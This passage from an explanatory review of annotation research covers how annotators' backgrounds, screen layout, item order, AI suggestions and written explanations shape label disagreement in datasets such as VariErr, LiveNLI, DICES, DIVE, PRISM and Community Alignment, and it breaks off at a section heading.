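Because each group also gave its own view, the researchers could check the predictions. On the general comments, Democrats' predictions of Republicans' majority answers matched those answers with a kappa of 0.37, and independents' predictions did so with a kappa of 0.35. The two sets of predictions agreed more with each other (0.49). The gap was far wider on abortion, where Republicans and independents largely agreed about what Democrats would find offensive (0.57), but their predictions matched Democrats' own answers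 no better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). A moderation team without any Democrats could therefore largely agree about Democrats' reactions and still be wrong.

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst at predicting others and the hardest for others to predict. But on the general comments, all six kappas for predictions lie between 0.35 and 0.46, and a group's majority may be based on as few as six people. For comments about guns, nearly every kappa is close to zero, even between the groups' own views. Political division may partly explain this, but noise in such small groups could produce the same result. The abortion figures are better evidence that predicting a group's views can't replace asking its members.

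### Screen layout and order

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) varied the arrangement of the questions but not their wording. They randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to one of five versions of a task, which was to judge whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. All versions used the same definitions and 3,000 tweets, and each tweet received three judgements per version.

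| Arrangement | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

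The shares of tweets labelled offensive and hateful each varied by about seven percentage points. The single screen gave the lowest figure for both. The researchers suspect this design is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, but the hate speech button came first, so this explains the low share of offensive tweets better than the low share of hateful ones. Seeing the two labels side by side may also have led annotators to distinguish more sharply between them. The researchers could not separate these explanations and regret not testing a screen with the buttons reversed.

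When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they applied whichever label they were asked about in the second round less often, possibly because they were tired. The size of such effects varies between experiments. In an earlier experiment with separate screens, which Kern and colleagues cite, annotators labelled 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second. The comparable gap in the newer experiment is only 1.4 percentage points.

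The majority label for a tweet also often differed between versions, especially for hate speech. This is weaker evidence than the overall shares, because each majority rests on three people, and two groups of three would often disagree even if they saw identical screens. The experiment could not measure how often, because it had no second group with the same screen.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model, on each version's labels and tested each trained model on labels from all five versions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on tweets with and without the label. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 0.77 and the others 0.79 to 0.80. For hate speech, all five scored 0.68 to 0.70. Models did no better when the training and test labels came from the same version, so they do not seem to have learned the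 quirks of a particular version.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that some language models used as annotators are also sensitive to the format of a question. GPT-4o mini almost always answered no when asked 20 times whether one business model was better than another, but it leaned towards yes when asked to answer on a five-point scale or as a probability. The model o4-mini was more consistent.

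The order of the items also matters. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three crowdsourced datasets that an item's label depended partly on the items before it (*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*). Someone who has just answered "yes" may be more or less likely to do so again, and a poor item can raise or lower the next item's score. Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found that judgements changed with the order of items (*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*). If everyone sees the same order, it biases their judgements in the same direction, and collecting more judgements won't remove the bias.

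### Labels suggested by AI

Many projects now show annotators a language model's answer and ask them to correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In the main part of the experiment, annotators chose from 20 themes to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about topics such as vaccination decisions during the Covid pandemic. One group worked unaided, while other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, either as a list or already highlighted on the form. Five people in each group labelled each excerpt.

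At least three of the five annotators chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81 to 87 per cent when they saw the suggestions. All five chose 8 per cent of the themes without suggestions and 38 per cent when the form highlighted them. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, so someone using the labels to study vaccination would have drawn a different conclusion about people's motives.

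The assisted labels also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when themes are missed or wrongly added, was 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but were no faster. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with suggestions and 54 without, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions.

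GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might make better suggestions, which could improve the labels on questions that have a right answer. But even good suggestions are a problem for a label distribution, because five people who have all seen the same answer no longer give five independent judgements.

Suggestions can mislead people on factual questions too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had in fact written the figures and planted errors among them. People who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. Among the participants who had described their attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier, those who were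 more sceptical caught more of the errors. A bonus for the most accurate annotators made no clear difference.

### Separating opinion from format

These results support the objection that preserving every disagreement also preserves some that the annotation form created. Kern and colleagues treat the effect of the layout as noise if each tweet has one true label. But if the answers from every layout are equally valid, they argue, researchers who change the layout also change the concept they measure, perhaps without noticing. In either case, a label distribution from a single layout is doubtful evidence of what people think in general.

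A pilot with one format can expose confusing instructions or, as with the YouTube comments, an unbalanced group of annotators, but it can't show how the format affects the labels. Measuring that effect takes at least two formats and, ideally, two groups of annotators for each. If groups with the same format differ by two points and groups with different formats differ by seven, most of the seven-point gap comes from the format.

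Kern and colleagues recommend building such variation into the main collection as well. Random item order works on the same principle, because each item then comes early for some people and late for others. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrast phrases in research papers, had two annotators label phrases in random order. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label as before 61 times and the other 67 times. One of them labelled 5.6 per cent of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, which was done on a different day. Because the order was random, this shift affected all types of paper alike and did little harm to comparisons between them.

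Researchers can test the effect of AI suggestions by having the same people annotate with and without them. *AnnoABSA* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling opinions about particular features of a product or service, describes a trial in which eight experts worked on two days, once with suggestions and once without. The researchers varied the order of the two conditions and the texts used in each, so that practice or an easy batch would not be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

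Even with randomization, an average over five layouts depends on which five were chosen, and mixing layouts adds to the spread of answers on each item unless the dataset records which layout each annotator saw. Randomization also doesn't help with differences that researchers introduced on purpose. For example, an average of people's personal reactions to a post and their judgements under a company's policy would measure neither.

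## Studies that collect and check annotators' explanations

Comparing formats shows how much the format changes a group's answers, but not why each person chose a label. Some researchers therefore ask annotators for their reasons. In one inference item, the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators labeled the pair a contradiction. One assumed that both sentences were about the same season, which can't be both winter and summer. The other inferred that someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. An annotator who chose neutral thought the speaker might also complain about the summer heat.

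The annotator who chose contradiction and guessed that the speaker loves summer read the sentences the same way as the annotator who chose neutral. Both took the sentences to be about different seasons, and they disagreed only about how likely someone is to dislike both seasons. A vote count would instead group the first annotator with the other one who chose contradiction.

### Highlighted words and written reasons

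In 2018, Camburu and colleagues created e-SNLI by adding highlighted words and written explanations to the SNLI sentence pairs. For HateXplain, a collection of social media posts from 2020, annotators highlighted the words behind their decision to call a post hateful or offensive.

Highlights are easy to compare, but the same highlighted words can reflect different reasons. *LiTEx* (2025), a study of e-SNLI, describes two annotators who both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One meant that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other meant that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Highlights are least useful when an annotator's reason is that the premise leaves something out, because the premise then contains nothing to mark.

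The annotators who wrote e-SNLI's explanations were shown the label already recorded as correct and asked to explain it. Some might have chosen another label themselves, so their explanations can't show where disagreement comes from. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* calls an explanation "ecologically valid" only if the same annotator chose the label and wrote the explanation.

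### Why annotators choose different labels

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) describe the dataset they collected on this principle in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, the later version of that study. LiveNLI contains 1,415 explanations for 122 sentence pairs from MNLI. The original annotators had disagreed on 110 of these pairs. For LiveNLI, at least ten of 48 native English speakers judged each pair. They chose one or more labels, explained them in a few sentences and highlighted the relevant words. Annotators were instructed to spell out the possible meanings of anything they found ambiguous, and not to repeat the sentences.

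One of the researchers then read the explanations and sorted the pairs by the cause of the disagreement. The most common cause, and the only one for 28 pairs, was that annotators differed in how far they went beyond the text to what is probable. For example, one pair was about wax models on display in a museum. All five original annotators had chosen neutral for the claim that thousands of people come to see the models. In LiveNLI, neutral received 73 per cent and entailment 23 per cent. One annotator chose neutral because the text gives no visitor numbers, while another chose entailment because museums generally draw crowds.

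For 21 pairs, annotators disagreed only because of the meaning of a word or phrase. For another 15, they had judged different claims within the same sentence. Both causes apply to a pair about the American television host George Stephanopoulos. In the first sentence, most pundits side with Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. In the second, he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. The labels were 40 per cent entailment, 30 per cent neutral and 30 per cent contradiction.

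One annotator chose entailment because "most pundits" means a very large following. Another chose neutral because "most" could mean two pundits out of three. Others focused on the word "because". An annotator who chose contradiction accepted that Stephanopoulos might have a large following, but thought that nobody gains one overnight from a single issue. People who chose opposite labels could therefore agree about the size of his following but disagree about its cause. Splitting the sentence into two claims would remove that part of the disagreement, but collecting more votes on the original sentence would not.

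Jiang and de Marneffe had previously classified 110 of the pairs by studying the sentences, without explanations from annotators. Their classification had no category for cases where annotators judged different claims. The new classification agreed only weakly with theirs (0.30 on a chance-corrected scale). Some of the disagreement comes from the change in categories, but the result suggests that even experts are poor at guessing annotators' reasons from the sentences alone. The explanations also showed that six responses, across three pairs, came from people who had misread the text.

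### Different reasons for the same label

Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases like the winter example, in which annotators gave the same label for very different reasons. The *LiTEx* researchers looked for this in 1,002 e-SNLI items, each with three explanations. They sorted the explanations into eight kinds. Six rely on the text:

- what a phrase refers to
- sentence structure
- word meaning
- implied meaning
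- missing information
- logical conflict

The other two rely on everyday facts and on expectations about how people and things usually behave. In 61 per cent of items, annotators gave more than one kind of explanation. The share was 78 per cent for entailment and 48 per cent for neutral, where people often just point out that information is missing.

These figures probably overstate how often people reason differently. Under the *LiTEx* scheme, "Tall and short are not the same" is about word meaning and "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" is about logical conflict, though the two may be one thought in different words. The people who wrote the e-SNLI explanations were also justifying a label they had been given. In LiveNLI, the researchers looked for different assumptions or a focus on different parts of the sentence, and found either in only about 13 per cent of pairs.

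In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the eight categories to explanations that annotators gave for their own labels. Annotators often agreed on a label for different kinds of reason, but those who gave the same kind of reason usually agreed. In one exception, the first sentence says an author "began with a set of hunches" about what can go wrong in running an agency, and the second says the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the text doesn't make clear whether they were. Another chose contradiction because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." That is nearly the same reason, and under the usual definitions it supports neutral. The two may have understood the text alike and disagreed about what "contradiction" means.

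### Testing whether a label is a mistake

Annotators can also use explanations to check labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 MNLI pairs taken from ChaosNLI. The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They could give a pair more than one label but had to explain each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations.

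At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without the writers' names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgements. They didn't have to agree. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. The second says they can cost as much as $5.

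| Label | Chosen by | Explanation | Accepted in round two by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Annotator 4 | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | nobody |
| Neutral | Annotator 1 | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | all four |
| Neutral | Annotator 3 | The text gives no maximum | all four |
| Contradiction | Annotator 2 | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | annotators 3 and 4 |

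The labels entailment and contradiction are both errors here. Two people found the explanation for contradiction convincing, but the annotator who wrote it no longer did.

Other pairs kept more than one label. In one, the premise is that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Entailment and neutral each had an annotator who stood by the label. Another annotator had chosen contradiction, reasoning that "savor" means understand rather than enjoy, but abandoned that label.

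If each label counts once per pair, the annotators gave 878 labels, and 129 of them (14.7 per cent) were errors. The error rate was 25 per cent for contradiction, 20 per cent for entailment and 6 per cent for neutral. The paper also reports self-identified errors in 188 pairs, or 37.6 per cent. Since 129 wrong labels can't affect 188 pairs, that figure presumably includes pairs where an annotator rejected their own explanation but another annotator's explanation kept the label from counting as an error. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.5, so much of the variation remained.

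The error rate depends heavily on who judges the labels. If at least two of the other three annotators had to support one of a label's explanations, 27 per cent of labels would have failed. But people tend to be biased against explanations for labels they disagree with, as *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation* notes, so these rejections may partly repeat the original disagreement. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how sentences connect to each other, the researchers examined 300 annotations themselves and attributed 11 per cent to error.

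Asking annotators to judge their own labels has problems too. They may have rejected some labels because of the kind of wavering that Abercrombie and colleagues measured, or because other people's arguments changed their minds. The test also misses mistakes that annotators stand by. In one pair, Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head" as "he" steps across a threshold. Three annotators said this means that Tommy hurt his own head, and all three later confirmed it. The more natural reading is that Tommy hit someone who was coming through the door.

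### Finding errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Some methods trained a small language model on the labels and flagged those to which the model kept assigning a low probability. GPT-4 instead rated how well each explanation supported its label. The researchers compared these rankings with simple rankings based on people's votes and judgements.

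| Basis of the ranking | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Chance | 15 |
| Best method using a small trained model | 24 |
| Votes of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators | 35 |
| Number of VariErr annotators who chose the label | 42 |
| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 46 |
| The other annotators' judgements of the explanations | 47 |

GPT-4 nearly matched the human judges on the first hundred labels but did worse over the whole ranking, where its average precision was 31 out of 100 and theirs was 47. It had an advantage over the small models, which weren't given the explanations. The best ranking, at 50, didn't use explanations either. It ordered labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them and used a small model to break ties. These results don't show that explanations are essential for finding errors, although they were essential for deciding what counted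 as an error.

*EVADE* (2025) extends the VariErr procedure by using language models to write explanations as well as check them. Leonardelli and colleagues gave the VariErr explanations to participants in a competition, and *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses them to generate explanations that match a particular annotator.

### Letting annotators argue

The VariErr annotators read each other's reasons but couldn't reply. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) arranged live discussions among 316 Mechanical Turk workers. Some judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a task that had official guidelines.

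Everyone first labelled items alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one member had disagreed with the other two, and each group discussed the item in two rounds of text chat. Afterwards, each member privately chose one of the two original labels or a third option, "irresolvable". The researchers counted a disagreement as resolved only if all three members chose the same original label.

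Across 308 discussions, groups were less likely to resolve an item if members said it was a matter of personal taste, the definition was vague or the text contained contradictory evidence. Once the analysis allowed for such factors, disagreements about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than those about places. This suggests that subjective and objective disagreements can occur within the same task, so labelling the whole task as one or the other is too crude. The evidence is not conclusive, since participants named the causes after the discussion and some may have called an item subjective because their group had failed to agree.

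Discussion can also produce agreement through social pressure. The researchers tried to limit this with pseudonyms, private final answers and the "irresolvable" option, although they also offered a bonus when the whole group chose the correct answer. In about a third of the discussions, one member had dropped out and left two people with opposing views. The odds of resolution in full groups, where two people faced one dissenter, were about half those in these pairs. If dissenters had given in to the majority, the full groups should have resolved their disagreements more often, although three people have more ways to end up divided than two.

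Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that discussion can make answers more accurate, but as with AI suggestions, the answers are no longer independent. The published dataset includes the original labels, the revised ones and the conversations, so researchers don't have to choose between independent and revised labels.

### Estimating a crowd's answers from four explanations

*Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could use four explained labels, which contain more information than four votes, to estimate how a hundred people would vote. The test used 341 sentence pairs that had four explanations in VariErr and 100 votes in ChaosNLI. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave a model each pair as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. Models tend to favour certain positions, such as option A, so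 they averaged the results over every order of the options.

One of the error measures, total variation distance, is the share of votes that would have to move to turn the estimate into the real distribution. With the four VariErr annotators' labels as the estimate, 30 of every 100 votes would have to move on average. Mixtral's estimate was off by 34 votes when it was given only the sentences, 30 when it was also given the explanations, and 24 when the explanations came with their labels. With probabilities calculated the same way, Llama 3's error fell only from 28 to 27 at best.

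The researchers then trained smaller models on these estimates. Although Mixtral's estimates were closer to the human votes, a small model trained on them had an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for one trained on Llama's estimates and 0.65 for one trained on real ChaosNLI distributions. A small average distance doesn't show that the estimates vary from item to item as human votes do. For example, an estimate of one third for every label on every pair would be 35 votes off, compared with 44 for MNLI's single labels, but it wouldn't show which pairs people disagree on. Llama's estimates followed the human pattern across items more closely than Mixtral's.

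Explanations are expensive to collect, so *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations written by the models. For the same 341 pairs, the table shows how many votes in 100 would have to move.

| What the model saw besides the sentences | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 28.9 |
| Four human labels with human explanations | 26.9 | 22.3 |
| The same labels with machine-written explanations | 26.6 | 22.6 |
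| One machine-written explanation for each possible label, with no human labels | 31.0 | 27.5 |

Machine-written explanations worked as well as human ones when they supported labels that people had chosen. Without those labels, the machine-written explanations helped GPT-4o only slightly and made Llama's estimates worse on this measure. Much of the useful information about people therefore seems to have come from the four labels.

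The content of the explanations still mattered. Llama's estimates became clearly worse when the researchers replaced human explanations with irrelevant ones supporting the same labels. But irrelevant text may mislead a model, so a prompt with the labels but no explanations would have been a better test of what explanations add. The explanations didn't have to be convincing, though. One person reviewed 1,581 of Llama's explanations, and the rejected ones worked at least as well as the accepted ones.

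A model that is given a label and asked to justify it is doing the same task as the people who wrote the e-SNLI explanations. Its explanation may help to estimate a label distribution, but it isn't evidence of what any annotator was thinking.

### Cost, hindsight and small groups

Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, so the four together spent roughly 20 minutes per pair. A hundred ChaosNLI votes take 17 to 22 minutes at the median speed. About the same annotation time can therefore produce either a fairly stable distribution without reasons or checked reasons from four people. LiveNLI paid $0.60 for each response, so ten explained responses cost at least $6 per pair.

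It is also unclear how far to trust the reasons annotators give. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses VariErr, treats explanations written during labelling as a record of the annotator's reasoning at the time rather than a later rationalization. Writing the explanation straight away prevents forgetting and is clearly better than explaining somebody else's label. But a person can choose a label on impulse and make up a reason seconds later. Having to give a reason may also change the label, if people prefer answers they can defend. A study could test for this effect by randomly assigning some annotators to label the same items without explaining them, but LiveNLI and VariErr had no such group.

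Explanations take so much work that they usually come from only a few people, whose habits then have a large influence. Among four LiveNLI annotators whom Hong and colleagues compared, one relied on expectations about the world in 54 per cent of explanations and another in 16 per cent. On the pair about the author's hunches, three of these four chose contradiction and one chose neutral, while the four VariErr annotators favoured neutral over contradiction by three to one.

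## Surveys of annotators whose backgrounds are recorded

Four people can explain their labels in detail, but their reasons don't show how common each view is or who tends to hold it. To find out, several teams have selected annotators the way pollsters select respondents. They set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity, ask annotators about themselves, and link each annotator's answers to all of their labels.

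Quotas can make a sample representative or balanced. A representative sample matches the population's proportions, so a group that makes up 6 per cent of a country supplies about six of every hundred annotators. This is the right design for estimating what the country thinks, but six people are too few to describe their group. A balanced sample recruits equal numbers from each group, which makes groups easier to compare, but its overall average gives small groups more weight than they have in the population.

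### Judging the safety of chatbot conversations

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used annotators with a balanced mix of backgrounds. The conversations come from a collection of 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Annotators judged whether the chatbot's last reply was safe.

The DICES dataset has two parts. For DICES-990, 173 annotators in the United States and India judged 990 conversations. Each annotator saw only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 judgements. For DICES-350, 123 annotators in the United States all judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements per conversation.

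The DICES-350 annotators answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as bias, misinformation and dangerous content. A "yes" to any of them counted as an overall judgement of "unsafe". By this rule, about 60 per cent of the overall judgements were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

DICES-350 was meant to have 12 equal groups of annotators, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups, but recruitment fell short. Of the 25 White annotators who remained, 18 belonged to Generation X or were older, and only two were millennials. A simple comparison of White annotators with everyone else is therefore partly a comparison of older people with younger ones.

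Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, tried to separate such effects. They open with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Among the annotators, 61 called it unsafe and 35 called it safe. Of the 23 Black annotators, 16 (70 per cent) answered "unsafe", compared with 9 of the 25 White annotators (36 per cent). The gap is wide, but the groups are small and the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration.

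For the full analysis they combined both parts of the dataset, with 252 annotators and 1,340 conversations, and fitted what statisticians call a multilevel model. In simplified form:

tendency to answer "unsafe" = overall level + this annotator's habits + this conversation's content + effects of the annotator's background

The researchers included the term for habits because 350 judgements from one strict person are not 350 independent pieces of evidence about that person's ethnic group. They also let the effects of gender, age and education differ between ethnic groups.

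Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. East Asian women had about 54 per cent lower odds than White men of rating a conversation as more unsafe. South Asian women, by contrast, were less likely than White annotators to answer "safe". Age also had a strong effect, though the paper is inconsistent about whether older or younger people were stricter.

The severity of a conversation also affected some groups' answers more than others'. The estimated chance of an "unsafe" answer from Indigenous annotators rose from 20 per cent for conversations that experts had rated benign to 53 per cent for those rated extreme. For White annotators, it rose by 11 percentage points. There were ten Indigenous annotators, so this finding needs to be tested on a larger sample. The estimate that Indigenous annotators without a college education were 3.12 times as likely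 as White annotators to report a conversation as unsafe is even less certain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

### Judging the safety of images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included several of the same researchers, later applied the design to AI-generated images. The team crossed two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups to get 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After quality checks, 637 annotators remained. The dataset, called DIVE, has 1,000 items, each made up of a prompt and the resulting image. Each annotator judged about 50 items, and every item received 20 to 30 judgements. Annotators rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found the item and, separately, how harmful they thought others would find it.

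The groups differed, but only slightly. If a woman and a man rate how harmful comparable images are to themselves, the woman gives the higher score with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The widest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White annotators, at 0.57. The figure was 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age bands. All three gaps narrowed when annotators predicted what others would find harmful.

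Small differences can still change whether particular images are flagged. The researchers repeatedly drew five judgements from one group and five from everyone else to simulate two small safety teams. The South Asian, Latin American and Black groups each tended to flag as biased 24 to 28 images that the other annotators passed, or roughly one in eighteen of the 450 images in the bias category.

Both datasets also contain judgements from specialists. In DICES-350, safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 per cent of conversations, nearly always because the experts found a conversation unsafe and the crowd did not. In DIVE, by contrast, annotators trained in a safety policy missed many biased images that the crowd found harmful. The DIVE team had chosen images on which the policy-trained annotators disagreed, and it did not know those annotators' backgrounds, so the gap could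 come from their training or from who they were. These results don't support a general rule that ordinary annotators are stricter or more lenient than specialists.

### Linking preferences to personal profiles

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people what they want from a chatbot, whereas safety judgements concern what it should avoid. The 1,500 participants, English speakers born in 75 countries, first completed a survey. They gave their age, religion, education and other details, described their values in their own words, and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave.

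Each participant then held up to six conversations, some on any topic and others on personal values or a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 language models replied to the participant's opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The best-rated model continued the conversation. Researchers can turn these scores into preference comparisons by treating the higher-scored reply as preferred, and the scores also show how strong the preference was.

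The researchers used the data to study how much the choice of annotators affects which model ranks highest. Rankings varied between groups. For example, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so not every such shift reflects a regional preference.

In another test, small panels drawn from the American participants each picked the model they rated highest, and the researchers checked how well everyone else liked the choice. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 White people tended to choose models that suited the whole population better but non-White participants worse. Even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick.

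In PRISM, only the British and American samples, of about 300 people each, were designed to match their countries' populations. Coverage of the rest of the world is sparse. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset on values in several countries, reports that PRISM has nine participants from India, nine from Japan and one each from Brazil and Malaysia.

Another limitation of PRISM for studying disagreement is that participants wrote their own messages, so usually only one person judged a given set of replies. Two people's scores may differ because their tastes differ or because they asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues found some overlap, including a cluster of near-identical messages from seven religious and seven non-religious people asking whether God exists. People in such clusters still preferred different replies, but PRISM wasn't designed to produce these clusters.

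### When all the replies are alike

Even many judgements of the same replies can miss a disagreement. Suppose two people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One would like a reply that draws on their faith, and the other would like a secular one. If all four replies are secular, both people have to choose on other grounds, perhaps length or tone, and they may even pick the same reply. Xu and colleagues criticize preference datasets for collapsing several judgements into a single label, but keeping every judgement would not reveal this disagreement, because the replies offered no choice between religious and secular.

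In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how often this is likely to happen, using two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first is between traditional values, such as religion, and "secular-rational" values, which emphasize reason and social change. The second is between "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, meaning individual autonomy.

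The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a request for travel tips, in a local language and chose among four replies to each. Two replies leaned towards opposite ends of a contrast, either traditional versus secular-rational or survival-oriented versus self-expressive. A third was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary reply of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers scored a choice as 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's scores on each contrast. In all five countries, these averages spread widely around the middle.

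Next, the researchers had 21 language models answer the same requests freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced reply and scored it in the same way. On replies whose leaning the researchers already knew, GPT-4o was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time. In English, nearly all the models leaned both secular-rational and self-expressive on average.

In the headline result, the models' replies matched 41 per cent of people's preferences. The researchers calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each contrast and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure describes where people stand on two broad scales. It doesn't mean that 59 per cent of people disliked the models' answers, and the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama reply. Some of the variation among people must also be due to chance, because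 each person's position on a contrast is based on only about seven requests. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

More direct evidence comes from sets of four replies, the number that annotators typically see. When a model generated four replies independently, the set included at least one traditional reply only 15 per cent of the time and at least one survival-oriented reply 30 per cent of the time. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably increase the variety of values in the replies.

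### Asking for different replies

Sampling replies independently is an inefficient way to find a rare kind. If each reply has a 4 per cent chance of being traditional, four replies will include at least one traditional reply about 15 per cent of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). Raising that chance to 60 per cent would take 23 replies, far more than anyone would want to compare.

Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and a marker at the start of each reply. The model can then use its earlier replies to avoid repeating them. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15 to 60 per cent and of survival values from 30 to 53 per cent, although the instruction named neither.

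They then tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn a preference. They took the opening messages from PRISM and made three training sets with different replies:

- independent replies from Llama 3.3 70B
- PRISM's original replies from 21 models
- four deliberately different replies from Llama 3.3 70B

For each of the four values, GPT-4o marked the reply that expressed it best. The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models by four methods. The simplest was to put ten examples in the prompt, and the other three changed the model through further training. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's replies with the original model's.

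Models trained on either set of independent replies expressed the target value better than the original about half the time, which is no better than chance. Models trained on the deliberately different replies did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Replies from one model asked for variety were thus better training material than replies from 21 models that were not asked for it.

Only the replies changed, so the experiment isolates their effect. No people took part, and GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and graded the outcome. The result therefore shows that a model can learn a consistent preference from varied replies, but not that it would satisfy the people who hold that preference. This conclusion does not cover tests with reward models trained on human choices.

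### The Community Alignment data

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect a dataset, Community Alignment, with paid annotators from the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately different replies and one ordinary reply. They picked the best of the four, then wrote the next message. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
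|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Models that wrote the replies | 21 | 1 |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | on whole conversations | on 44% of comparisons |

Only the 2,582 shared prompts can show disagreement over the same replies. Ten choices among four replies give a rough label distribution for each prompt, but researchers can look across all the prompts for patterns in who chooses what. The written feedback is more specific than PRISM's because annotators explained a particular choice. For example, one annotator preferred a reply about a child's development for its "measured advice".

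*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that Community Alignment records which reply an annotator liked best but not by how much, a gap that PRISM does not have. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) lists political stance among the annotator details in Community Alignment, whereas PRISM has religion, employment and marital status. The 15,000 people in the YouGov survey are separate from Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators. The researchers balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, but describe only the survey as nationally representative.

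### How much background explains

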